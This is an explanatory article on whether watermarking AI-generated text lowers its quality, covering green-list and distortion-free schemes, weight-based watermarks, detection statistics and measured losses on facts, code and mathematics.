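# Does making AI output traceable reduce its quality?

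## What is a watermark, and what would it mean for one to reduce quality?

An AI watermark is a statistical pattern in a text, image or recording produced by an AI model. Anyone who has the key, a secret value, can test for the pattern to estimate whether the output came from that model. Everyone else should be unable to tell a watermarked output from an unwatermarked one.

Text watermarks have recently moved from research into everyday products. By October 2024, Google was watermarking its Gemini chatbot's answers. Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that future Claude models would carry a watermark. OpenAI followed in October 2026 with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Anthropic and OpenAI both give the European Union's AI Act as their reason.

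The announcements started an argument about quality, which the blogger Keyvan (2026) follows in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*. The technology writer John Gruber called it "unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice an iota of clarity" to hide clues to a text's origin. Many who replied to him asked how anyone would define or measure quality, and some argued that a watermark doesn't affect it. Anthropic says its method has no practical impact on the quality or content of what Claude writes. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "quality" means, and both questions depend on how a language model uses random numbers.

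### How a language model selects its words

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Typical vocabularies hold 50,000 tokens or more, according to Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each step the model takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a number, the logit *l*, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

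*p*ₖ = exp(*l*ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ)

These probabilities are the model's output distribution for that step. Software outside the neural network then draws a random number to select a token. If the tokens were laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability, the selected token would be the one whose stretch contains the random number. The software adds that token to the text, and the cycle repeats.

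Developers usually adjust the probabilities before the model draws a token. A setting called temperature makes likely tokens more or less dominant, and other settings exclude unlikely ones altogether. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's text watermark SynthID-Text, uses "the LLM distribution" to mean the probabilities after all such adjustments. The baseline for judging a watermark therefore already reflects human choices about what reads well.

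How much the random number matters depends on the entropy of the distribution, which measures how open the choice of token is. In bits, entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ. In Anthropic's low-entropy example, "2 + 2 =", the next token is almost always "4". If "4" has a probability of 0.99 and one other token has the rest, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and with complete certainty it is zero. In its higher-entropy example, "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. If each has a probability of one half, the entropy is one bit. Context can change which token is most likely. In a discussion of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the obvious token after "2 + 2 =" is "5".

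When entropy is high, the model picks tokens largely by chance, and a watermark can use that randomness to leave its pattern. At zero entropy, every random number yields the same token, so a watermark can leave a pattern only by forcing an unlikely word into the text.

### Labels, records and watermarks

A provider that wants its output to be traceable can attach a label to the file, keep a record of everything its model generates, or place a watermark in the output.

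The usual label follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. It is a small, cryptographically signed note in the file's metadata, the information that accompanies a file but isn't part of its visible content. Anthropic attaches such notes to image files that Claude produces. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes and screenshots among the things that can destroy them, so OpenAI also adds a watermark to its images. Signed metadata needs a file, as the software engineer Sean Goedecke points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026), but a chatbot's answer is ordinary text. A user who copies a paragraph of it into an email copies only the words.

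A record of outputs survives copying because the provider compares the words themselves with stored texts or with fingerprints computed from them. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes a version that tolerates some rewording because it matches passages by meaning, though five rounds of automated paraphrasing can cut its accuracy by 75%. Only the model's owner can run it. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised two further difficulties. A provider that answers questions about its database may reveal how other people have used the model, and a match proves little when anybody might produce the same text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text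 Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* suggests letting search engines index the records of free AI models. This would make matches easier to find but worsen the privacy problem.

Neither a label nor a record alters a single word or pixel. Whatever they cost in storage or privacy, they cannot make the output worse. A watermark lies in the choice of words, so it travels with copied text and can survive some editing, as Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) notes of Anthropic's. For the same reason it is the only one of these methods that could affect quality. (Cruder marks consist of odd characters, such as a non-standard space, which find-and-replace removes. Anthropic says that its watermark adds no hidden characters.)

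Detection software that looks for typical AI phrasing needs no cooperation from the provider and doesn't change the output. But it guesses from style, and Dathathri and colleagues warn that such tools do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. Another alternative to watermarking is to run a suspect text back through the model to see how well the model predicts it. Goedecke rejects this as too expensive and too likely to catch people who happen to write like the model.

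### Detection as a statistical test

A watermark detector tests the hypothesis that whoever wrote the text had no knowledge of the key. It computes a score from the text and the key, and rejects the hypothesis if the score passes a threshold.

Take a scheme in which the key sorts the vocabulary into two halves at random, afresh at each position, and the marked model favours one half. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the favoured tokens green. An ordinary writer lands on green about half the time. For a text of *T* tokens with *G* green ones, the score is

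*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

which is the surplus of green tokens measured in standard deviations. In 200 tokens of ordinary text one expects 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A threshold of *z* = 4 then corresponds to just over 128 green tokens, and chance alone produces so many about three times in 100,000. That figure is the false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly reports as marked. It holds only if the tokens count as separate pieces of evidence. A human article that repeats "Barack Obama" twenty times would score the same pair of words twenty times over, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase once.

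The opposite error is failing to detect a watermark. In the paper's experiments with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, watermarked passages of about 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% of the passages exceeded the detection threshold. Most of the missed passages had low entropy, and typical ones were near-copies of memorised human text. With a weaker watermark, the test missed 23% of passages, and raising the threshold to *z* = 5 increased that to 50%. The tabulated runs contained no false positives, but about 500 texts per run are far too few to confirm a false-positive rate of three in 100,000.

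Developers of deployed detectors must also choose a threshold. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of that length, 500 of which are watermarked. At those rates, the detector would flag 400 of the watermarked essays and 95 of the 9,500 unmarked ones, so nearly one in five flags would be false. A negative result is even less conclusive, because, as Anthropic explains of its own test, the text could still come from another company's model, which would use a different key.

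Detection is more reliable when the text is longer or its subject is more open-ended, but the provider controls neither. The provider can improve detection by making the pattern stronger, but this may reduce quality.

### Five things that "quality" can mean

In the weather sentence, "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of one half. A deliberately crude watermark could use the key to choose one of the two words, then use that word every time the choice comes up.

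This watermark does not change the probabilities of a single token when averaged over all possible keys. Each word still appears half the time, and a person without the key who reads one such sentence cannot notice any difference. Dathathri and colleagues call this property single-token non-distortion. It is the weakest of several guarantees, and earlier papers caused some confusion by describing them in much the same words.

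A watermark can preserve the probabilities of each token taken singly and still change the distribution of whole responses. Suppose a model writing a long weather report chooses between the same two equally likely words ten times. The unmarked model would use both words in all but 2 of 1,024 cases, whereas the marked model always uses the same word all ten times.

A watermark can also reduce diversity, the variation among answers to the same prompt. Even if the choice comes up only once per report, a thousand people who each ask for a report will all read "grey". None of them can tell from their own copy, but a company that orders a thousand product descriptions from the same model might notice the repetition. The SynthID-Text configuration that Dathathri and colleagues tested preserves the distribution of a single response, but they acknowledge that it reduces diversity between responses.

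Task performance need not follow any of this. The forecast is equally correct with either word, and a watermark that only swaps synonyms will not change a benchmark score. But a small increase in the probability of a wrong token in a sum or a line of code can ruin an answer, even if every other token stays the same.

Readers' preferences are what people report when they compare or rate answers. Readers may overlook a shift that a statistician can easily measure, and they may dislike something that no benchmark measures, such as the word "grey" repeated ten times on a page.

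Working schemes are less crude than this one. In Claude's, the choice depends on the preceding words as well as the key, so "overcast" may appear in one sentence and "grey" in the next. But the example shows that the same watermark can reduce quality in one sense and not in another.

The senses are connected in only one direction. If a watermark preserved the joint distribution of any number of responses, averaged over keys, then average task scores and ratings would also stay the same, because there would be no difference to detect. But readers may see no difference even if the probabilities have changed. A changed distribution is also not always worse, since developers change it on purpose whenever they set the temperature.

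Goedecke argues that text is so compressed that any change to a sentence will be noticeable, so marking it compromises quality. This is persuasive for edits to a finished sentence, but less so for a watermark that acts during generation. At that point the model has only a set of probabilities for the next word, and using a random number to choose "grey" rather than "overcast" does not damage an existing sentence. Gruber's standard of "not an iota" rules out even the smallest loss in any of the five senses of quality, so it is stricter than Anthropic's claim of "no practical impact", which allows for a small loss. Anthropic supports its claim with internal tests of content, creativity and readability, and with Google's comparisons of user ratings. That evidence bears mainly on how individual answers read, and much less on diversity.

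### Origins

Attempts to watermark text are older than chatbots. In 2001, Atallah and colleagues proposed hiding a mark by altering the grammatical structure of existing sentences, but according to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the strong watermarks of that period damaged the text considerably. The present approach dates from a lecture Aaronson gave in November 2022, halfway through a year at OpenAI. He wanted to make it harder to pass off a model's text as human work in plagiarism, mass propaganda or impersonation. His proposal left the model's probabilities alone and replaced the random number with one that only looks random, computed from a secret key. The OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, which needed a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal. OpenAI did not release a text watermark at the time. TechSpot reported in 2024 that one had been ready for about a year, and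 the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a survey from April 2023 in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. In January 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the green-list watermark and its code. Unlike Aaronson's proposal, their scheme changes the model's probabilities, raising those of the green tokens at every step.

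## How much quality is lost when a watermark changes word probabilities?

The green-list watermark changes the token probabilities after the model's computation and before the software draws a token at random. In the version that Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend, the software produces each token in five steps.

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. The software feeds the preceding token and the key into a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input.
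3. A random number generator started from that number splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ (gamma) of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. Half and half is a common choice.
4. The software adds a bonus δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
5. Softmax turns the adjusted logits into probabilities, and the software draws a token.

Some versions hash several preceding tokens instead of one. If the green tokens had a total probability of *g* before the bonus, a green token's probability changes from *p* to

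*p̂* = exp(δ) *p* / (1 − *g* + exp(δ) *g*)

and a red token's probability changes from *p* to *p* / (1 − *g* + exp(δ) *g*). The bonus therefore multiplies the odds of any green token against any red one by exp(δ), which is about 7.4 when δ = 2.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the green lists from the text alone, without the model or the prompt, and count the green tokens. For a green list of any size, the score is

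*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

which is the earlier formula when γ is one half. If 130 of 200 tokens are green and chance predicts 100, *z* is about 4.2, just over the threshold of 4.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a harsher rule that banned red tokens. Sixteen tokens were enough for detection, but the model could not write "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" was on the red list. When green tokens get a bonus instead, the model usually still picks a nearly certain token even if it is red.

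### How far the probabilities move

Suppose that in the weather sentence "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, that each word independently has a 50% chance of being green, and that δ = 2.

| Which words are green | How often, over all keys | Probability of "grey" |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| Only "grey" | 1/4 | 0.83 |
| Only "overcast" | 1/4 | 0.08 |

The less likely word's probability averages 0.43 over keys, slightly above its original 0.40, so the scheme isn't distortion-free. The shifts under particular keys can be much larger. A bonus of δ can move at most tanh(δ/4) of the total probability from red tokens to green ones. For δ = 2 that limit is 0.46, so the jump from 0.40 to 0.83 is close to the worst case.

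In the standard scheme, these shifts vary because the green list depends on the preceding word. "Grey" may become more likely after "and" but less likely after "cold". Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler scheme called Unigram in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, which uses the same green list at every position. Editing a word then cannot change the colour of its neighbour, but red words are less likely in everything the model writes under that key, and an observer with enough text may work out the list. Zhao and colleagues prove that the marked distribution stays close to the original at each step, as measured by a family of distances called Rényi divergences, though the guarantee weakens as δ grows.

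Small shifts in probability can still add up over many steps. In the "2 + 2 =" example, where a wrong token has a probability of 0.01, a bonus of δ = 2 raises the chance of an error to 6.9% when only the wrong token is green and lowers it to 0.1% when only "4" is. Averaged over keys, the chance of an error is 2.3%, more than double the original 1%. If a calculation has a hundred such steps and any error ruins it, the chance of a perfect result drops from 37% to 10%. Real models often give wrong tokens a lower probability than this, which makes errors less likely, but the watermark still multiplies rare errors in the same way.

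Raising δ brings diminishing gains in the share of green tokens. When many words fit equally well and half the vocabulary is green, that share is exp(δ) / (1 + exp(δ)), or 73% for δ = 1, 88% for δ = 2 and 99% for δ = 5. But the watermark multiplies the odds of choosing a wrong green token over a right red one by 2.7 at δ = 1 and by 148 at δ = 5.

Code, mathematics and factual answers lose the most quality because they have low entropy and tolerate few errors. *WaterMod* (2025) attributes the low entropy of mathematics to deterministic symbolic computation, and that of code to rigid syntax. *PromptMark* (2026) adds that changing even a few tokens can make a program invalid. Factual answers leave less choice of words than essays, since a date, for example, has only one acceptable value. Such predictable tokens also carry little of the watermark, so a provider needs a larger bonus to detect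 these texts as reliably as essays.

### Losses on facts, code and mathematics

In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy falls as a watermark becomes easier to detect. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Wikipedia passages and questions that the passages answered, and compared 1,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers at each setting. They adjusted the green-list watermark until the detector caught a chosen share of marked answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points when the detector caught 50% of marked answers, by 12.9 points when it caught 90%, and by 22.3 points when it caught 98%. Accuracy fell most for numbers and dates.

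Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, helps explain these losses. It was 1.45 for the unmarked answers, so the model had hardly any choice, and 12.98 when the watermark was strong enough for 90% detection. Where the model has so little choice, a detectable watermark often has to change which token is chosen.

Ye and colleagues found that the bonus can cause errors in two ways. It can make a wrong date more likely than the right one when the model is writing the date. It can also change an earlier word, for example by replacing "meeting" with "session". After that seemingly harmless swap, the model gives less weight to the passage and becomes more likely to write "May 21" instead of "May 12". The second kind of error builds up as the answer gets longer.

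In code, a watermark can reduce correctness and still be hard to detect. *RMCW* (2026) reports a test of a green-list watermark on MBPP, a set of 974 beginners' Python problems, again with Llama-3.1-8B. The share of programs that passed all their tests fell from 46.7% to 35.7% with the watermark. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught only 12.8% of the marked programs, compared with 99.7% of marked news articles of up to 500 tokens. *SWaRL* (2026) also found significantly lower correctness on four code benchmarks, but its watermark was mostly easy to detect.

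The results for mathematics are more mixed. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, a larger model that reasons before it answers, with δ = 2. Its score fell from 94.0% to 93.0% on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and from 70.0% to 69.2% on problems from the AIME competition. Unigram hardly changed the GSM8K score but cut the AIME score to 56.0%. *DenMark* (2026) reports larger green-list losses for LLaDA1.5-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its score fell from 57.6% to 53.2% on GSM8K and from 64.0% to 52.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

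These studies' results differ partly because fixing δ at 2 limits the quality loss but lets the detection rate vary, whereas Ye and colleagues fixed the detection rate and let the quality loss vary. A strong model also tends to give its top choice for the next token a higher probability, so a bonus of 2 changes that choice less often.

The changed probabilities may not account for all of the measured loss. In the MBPP test, Aaronson's scheme, which leaves the probabilities alone, scored 36.6%, almost as low as the green list. In the AIME test, SynthID-Text fell to 52.3%. A scheme that preserves the distribution should keep the average score, at least over many keys, so the use of a single key or the sampling setup may explain part of these drops. The results from Ye and colleagues are closer to what theory predicts. At 90% detection, a SynthID-style watermark lost 2.7 points and a version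 of Aaronson's scheme lost 3.7, compared with 12.9 for the green list. On those figures, changing the probabilities accounts for about nine or ten of the 12.9 points.

A watermark can also make a model's explanations worse while barely changing its accuracy. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) had models answer 2,000 questions from American medical licensing exams and write out their reasoning, with watermarks strong enough for 99% detection. Under a green-list watermark, the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 fell by only 0.7 points from 81.4%. But the share of answers that were correct and still contained a flawed argument, a misused term or some other defect rose from 11.4% to 20.9%. Another language model graded the answers, and a physician checked a sample of 650 items. The two agreed well on invented terms but less well on misused ones.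 Across the five watermarks in the study, errors included "pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole and "plutonium channels" for potassium channels.

Size did not guarantee safety. OpenBioLLM-70B, a specialised medical model, lost 17.4 points under the green list, while the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B held steady.

### Marking fewer tokens

Most of the harm comes from altering a minority of tokens, so a watermark can leave those alone. This can also make the watermark easier to detect. Suppose that 100 of the 200 tokens in the earlier example were open choices, 80 of them green, and that the other 100 were nearly certain, with 50 green by chance. Counting all 200 gives 130 green tokens and a *z* of 4.2. Counting only the open choices raises *z* to (80 − 50) / 5 = 6, because it leaves out the nearly certain tokens, which add noise but no signal.

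SWEET, a scheme designed for code, marks and counts only tokens whose entropy exceeds a threshold. Its detector needs access to a model to recompute the entropy at each position. Entropy is an imperfect guide to which tokens can be changed safely, because a model may be as unsure between two dates as between two synonyms, and only the synonyms can be swapped without harm. In the test by Ye and colleagues, SWEET lost 15.0 points at 90% detection, more than the ordinary green list. *PromptMark* and *SWaRL* both found that SWEET made code significantly less correct.

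*Learning to Watermark* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small neural network to choose which tokens to mark. Its three inputs are a numerical summary of the preceding text's meaning, the share of tokens marked so far, and the entropy. The network returns a number between 0 and 1, and the software applies the bonus if that number exceeds a threshold, which is lower when few tokens have been marked so far. Training has two goals. The first is a high detection score, and the second combines closeness in meaning to the unmarked text with a preference for marking high-entropy tokens. Training seeks a balance at which neither goal can improve without hurting the other.

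Wang and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 news texts and report the lowest perplexity of the methods they compared, with no loss of detectability. This is encouraging for news articles, but perplexity is a weak measure of usefulness. In the medical study, perplexity rose steadily with watermark strength on every model but did not track the losses of accuracy or the flaws in reasoning.

If the software can identify the important facts, it can exempt them from the watermark. Ye and colleagues extracted names, dates and numbers from the supplied passage and did not apply the bonus to those tokens. They then strengthened the watermark on other tokens to restore 90% detection, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points instead of 12.9. Also making the model attend more to the relevant part of the passage reduced the loss to 0.9 points. At 98% detection, however, the loss was still 6.3 points with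 both measures. The method needs a passage to extract facts from, so it can't be used when a model answers from memory.

Models that reason before answering make it easier to choose which text to watermark, because users often see only the final answer. Rieff and colleagues tested four such models with a green-list watermark. With δ = 5, marking both the reasoning and the answer made the output 36% to 69% longer, partly because the models kept rechecking what they had already established. Marking only the answer left quality at the unmarked level on every scale the researchers used. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* also leaves the reasoning unmarked, and gives a larger bonus to green tokens whose meaning fits that reasoning. With this scheme, Qwen3-32B scored 69.9% on the AIME problems, compared with 70.0% without a watermark.

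### Choosing among several marked versions

A green-list watermark may happen to suit a sentence under one random seed and spoil it under another. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *WaterSearch*, exploit this by writing several versions and keeping the best. For each chunk of text, the model produces one unmarked version and four marked ones, each with a different seed from a pool that depends on the key. The software scores a candidate by

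α × (similarity to the unmarked version) + (1 − α) × (share of green tokens)

where α sets the relative importance of quality and detection. It adds the winner to the text and moves on to the next chunk.

The detector has no record of which seed was chosen, so it tries all four and takes the highest green count. It must then correct for the extra tries, because 15 or more tokens in a chunk of 20 would be green by chance 2% of the time with one seed, but 8% with the best of four. The detector combines the corrected probabilities from all the chunks into a single test of the whole document.

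Lin and colleagues compared watermarks with and without this search at a detection rate of about 95%. For Qwen2.5-7B with the ordinary green list, the search raised the score on HotpotQA, a set of short-answer questions, from 36.1 to 45.9. It raised scores on two code completion tests from 15.2 to 20.2 and from 17.4 to 23.6, and the average over ten tasks from 17.6 to 21.5. With InternLM-7B, however, the ordinary green list did slightly better on both code tests without the search. The method also has the model write five versions of every chunk, and its detection procedure uses the prompt, which a teacher or editor checking a stray text would seldom have.

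### Watermarks in the model's weights

All of these schemes run in the software that selects the tokens, so anyone who downloads a model can turn off the watermark by replacing that software. For downloadable models, the pattern has to be in the weights, the billions of numbers the model learns in training.

GaussMark, proposed by Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, watermarks a model by adding a little random noise to some of its weights. This noise is the key. To test a text, the detector uses the original model to compute the gradient, the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more probable. It then measures how closely the gradient aligns with the noise. If the text is unrelated to the key, the score follows a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. Text from the marked model tends to score higher because the noise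 has made some wordings more likely. The owner has to keep the original weights private, since anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other to get the key. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) analyses this scheme and then improves it.

Zhao, Wu and Block measure the cost in quality by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. With no noise the divergence is zero, which is also its minimum, so at first it grows with the square of the change in the weights. The average squared size of the noise is σ²*d*, which gives

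average divergence ≤ *C* σ²*d*

where *C* depends on how sensitive the model is to changes in those weights. On the detection side, the bound on the rate of missed texts contains the factor (1 + ησ²)^(−*d*/2), where η describes the curvature of the model's log-probabilities. For small σ this is close to exp(−ησ²*d*/2). The product σ²*d* thus governs both sides. Doubling it doubles the limit on distortion but squares the factor in the missed-detection bound, turning one in ten into one in a hundred.

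That looks like a good tradeoff, but both results are upper limits, and neither shows that quality must fall. The detection bound also assumes a regular curvature that real neural networks may not have.

MarkTune starts from a weak GaussMark watermark and trains the model further by reinforcement learning, with the detection score as the reward. To preserve writing quality, a penalty keeps the model close to human-written text or to a stronger model of the same family. The usual penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier version, would work directly against the watermark, and when the researchers tried it they got no improvement over GaussMark. The table gives their results for 200-token continuations of news articles, with detection at a 1% false positive rate.

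| Watermark | Qwen3-4B: detected | Qwen3-4B: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: detected | Llama-2-7B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.92 | – | 6.55 |
| Green list, weaker setting | 96.4% | 5.51 | 88.6% | 7.09 |
| Green list, stronger setting | 99.8% | 6.65 | 99.6% | 8.14 |
| GaussMark | 78.8% | 5.16 | 71.2% | 6.78 |
| MarkTune | 96.4% | 5.04 | 98.2% | 6.75 |

On Qwen3-4B, MarkTune matches the weaker green list in detection but adds only 0.12 to perplexity, compared with the green list's 0.59. It also adds half as much perplexity as GaussMark and detects far more texts. MarkTune's advantage is less consistent elsewhere. When Llama-2-7B answered long-form questions, MarkTune raised detection from GaussMark's 62.2% to 93.0% but also raised perplexity slightly, from 8.13 to 8.19.

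The extra training could help by reducing the watermark's harm to quality or by improving the model in other respects. In the simplified setting that Zhao, Wu and Block analyse, the tuned weights equal those of an ideal model plus the same noise that GaussMark would add. By that analysis, the noise lowers quality as much as before, and the extra training makes up for it by improving the model in other respects. A comparison with the original, untuned model therefore somewhat understates the quality lost to the watermark.

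Results on tests of ability are similar to those for perplexity. GaussMark and MarkTune both had a negligible effect on MMLU, and MarkTune kept more of the model's skill at mathematics, and especially at code, than GaussMark did. *OpenStamp* (2026), another watermark for downloadable models, reports accuracy on three question-answering and common-sense benchmarks that is statistically indistinguishable from that of unmarked Llama-2-7B. But its detection score does not come from a statistical test, so it cannot be converted into a false positive rate as a *z*-score can.

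## How can a watermark leave the output distribution unchanged?

The green-list watermark changes the model's probabilities but leaves the random draw alone. Aaronson's proposal keeps the probabilities and computes the random numbers for the draw from the key. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random place, instead of rolling dice. The game plays out just as it would with dice, but anyone who knows the digits can check the moves against them afterwards.

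Such a watermark can be detected even though marked and unmarked texts come from the same distribution. The detector has the key used to generate the marked text, so it can test whether a text matches the key's numbers.

### What "distortion-free" means

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the unmarked model produces *x*, and *P*ₖ(*x*) the probability that the marked model produces it under key *k*. The watermark is distortion-free if, for every *x*,

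E*ₖ*[*P*ₖ(*x*)] = *P*(*x*)

where E*ₖ* is the average over all possible keys. Here *x* can be a single token or a whole response. The crude watermark that always writes the same one of two equally likely weather words meets the definition for a single word, but not for a report that makes the choice ten times.

The definition has a direct consequence for quality. Let *f*(*x*) be any score for a single text, such as an exam mark or a reader's rating. Its average for marked text is

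Σₓ *f*(*x*) E*ₖ*[*P*ₖ(*x*)] = Σₓ *f*(*x*) *P*(*x*)

which is its average for unmarked text. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, use this to dispute what they call the prevailing belief that a stronger watermark inevitably means worse text.

To preserve the distribution of whole responses, a watermarking scheme must use a rule that preserves each token's probabilities, and it must draw fresh random numbers at every step. When the numbers are independent, each token's probability, averaged over them, equals the model's own regardless of which tokens came before. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it also averages to the model's own.

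Most schemes obtain these numbers by hashing the key together with the last few tokens. When the same few tokens recur in a response, the hash would give the same numbers, so Hu and colleagues draw the next token without the watermark. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, instead prepare a long list of random numbers and use them in order from a random starting point. Their guarantee holds for any response no longer than the list.

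### Aaronson's rule

The ordinary method of drawing a token, with the tokens laid end to end along a line, would already be distortion-free if the random number came from the key. But to repeat the draw, a detector would need the length of each token's stretch of the line. Calculating those lengths requires the model and the prompt, and people who publish a chatbot's answer often leave out the prompt.

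Aaronson's rule avoids this by giving every token its own number. At each step the software computes a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token *i* in the vocabulary, and selects the token with the largest value of

*r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the token's probability. Suppose again that "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and that the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. The values are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.315 for "overcast" and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.410 for "grey", so the software writes "grey". With a number below 0.63, "grey" would have lost.

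The exponent keeps unlikely tokens from being chosen often. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a high power makes it much smaller, and a token with a probability of 0.01 has its number raised to the hundredth power. Even 0.99 then becomes 0.37.

To prove that each token wins exactly as often as it should, take the logarithm of each value and reverse its sign. The winner is now the token with the smallest value of

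*T*ᵢ = −ln(*r*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ

In the example, these values are 1.16 for "overcast" and 0.89 for "grey". Since *r*ᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that *T*ᵢ exceeds some number *t* is

Pr(*T*ᵢ > *t*) = Pr(*r*ᵢ < exp(−*p*ᵢ*t*)) = exp(−*p*ᵢ*t*)

This is the formula for an exponential waiting time, such as the time until a Geiger counter next clicks if it clicks at random *p*ᵢ times a minute on average. The rule is therefore equivalent to giving each token its own Geiger counter and selecting the token whose counter clicks first.

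For token *i* to win at time *t*, its counter must click at that moment, which has a probability density of *p*ᵢ exp(−*p*ᵢ*t*). Every other counter *j* must still be silent, which has a probability of exp(−*p*ⱼ*t*). Multiplying these together and adding up over all possible times gives

Pr(*i* wins) = ∫₀^∞ *p*ᵢ exp(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …)*t*) d*t* = ∫₀^∞ *p*ᵢ exp(−*t*) d*t* = *p*ᵢ

The second step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. So "grey" wins 40% of the time, averaged over keys, and the rule is distortion-free. (Many papers call it Gumbel sampling, because adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the probabilities and taking the largest sum gives the same result.)

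The detector needs only the text and the key. For each token, it recomputes *r* and adds −ln(1 − *r*) to the score. In unmarked text, *r* is uniform and each token adds 1 on average, so 200 tokens score about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. In marked text, the selected tokens tend to have high values of *r*. If each of the 200 tokens were a choice between two equally likely words, the average score would be 300. A token that was certain to appear still adds 1 on average, because it would have been selected whatever its *r*.

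### Shuffling the vocabulary

Kuditipudi and colleagues also found a way to detect a watermark based on drawing from the ordinary line, which statisticians call inverse-transform sampling. The key supplies a number *u* between 0 and 1 for each position, along with a random order for the vocabulary. The software lays the tokens along the line in that order and selects the one whose stretch contains *u*.

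If *u* is 0.7 and "overcast" comes first, the software writes "grey", because "overcast" covers the line only from 0 to 0.6. If "grey" comes first, it covers only 0 to 0.4, so the software writes "overcast". The order can't affect the probabilities, because the length of each token's stretch always equals its probability.

The shuffle makes detection possible without the model. A higher *u* tends to select a token later in the shuffled order, whatever the probabilities were. The detector converts each token's place in the order to a number between 0 and 1, then adds up the distances between these numbers and the corresponding values of *u*. The total is unusually small in marked text.

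Since each response begins at a random point in the list of numbers, the detector tries every starting point and keeps the best match. It then repeats the search with freshly generated lists. If the list used to write the text matches it better than all of 99 fresh ones, the *p*-value is 1 in 100. In tests on two small models, this method needed two to three times as many tokens as Aaronson's rule for similar confidence, but its key is much smaller, with one number per position instead of one for every token in the vocabulary.

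Hu and colleagues' permute-and-reweight sampling also shuffles the vocabulary along the line. It then discards the first half of the line, doubles the probabilities in the second half, and draws from what remains with an ordinary random number. The two orders of the weather words give these results:

| Order on the line | Probability of "overcast" | Probability of "grey" |
|---|---|---|
| "Overcast", then "grey" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
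| "Grey", then "overcast" | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The averages equal the original probabilities because every order is as likely as its reverse. Any part of a token's stretch that falls in the discarded half under one order falls in the doubled half under the reverse order. Individual keys change the probabilities about as much as in the green-list example, but in that example the average was 0.43 instead of the original 0.40.

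Hu and colleagues' detector compares each token's probability with and without the watermark. If "overcast" came first, the watermark raised the probability of "grey" from 0.4 to 0.8, so a text that says "grey" scores ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 for that token. The chance that an unmarked text's token scores add up to *t* or more is at most exp(−*t*), which is about 1 in 22,000 for a total of 10.

This test has two practical weaknesses. First, it requires the model's probabilities and so, ideally, the prompt. Second, if an editor inserts a token that the watermark had ruled out, such as "grey" under the second order, that token scores minus infinity and the whole text fails. Hu and colleagues fix the second problem with a modified score that allows for some mismatch between the expected and actual distributions.

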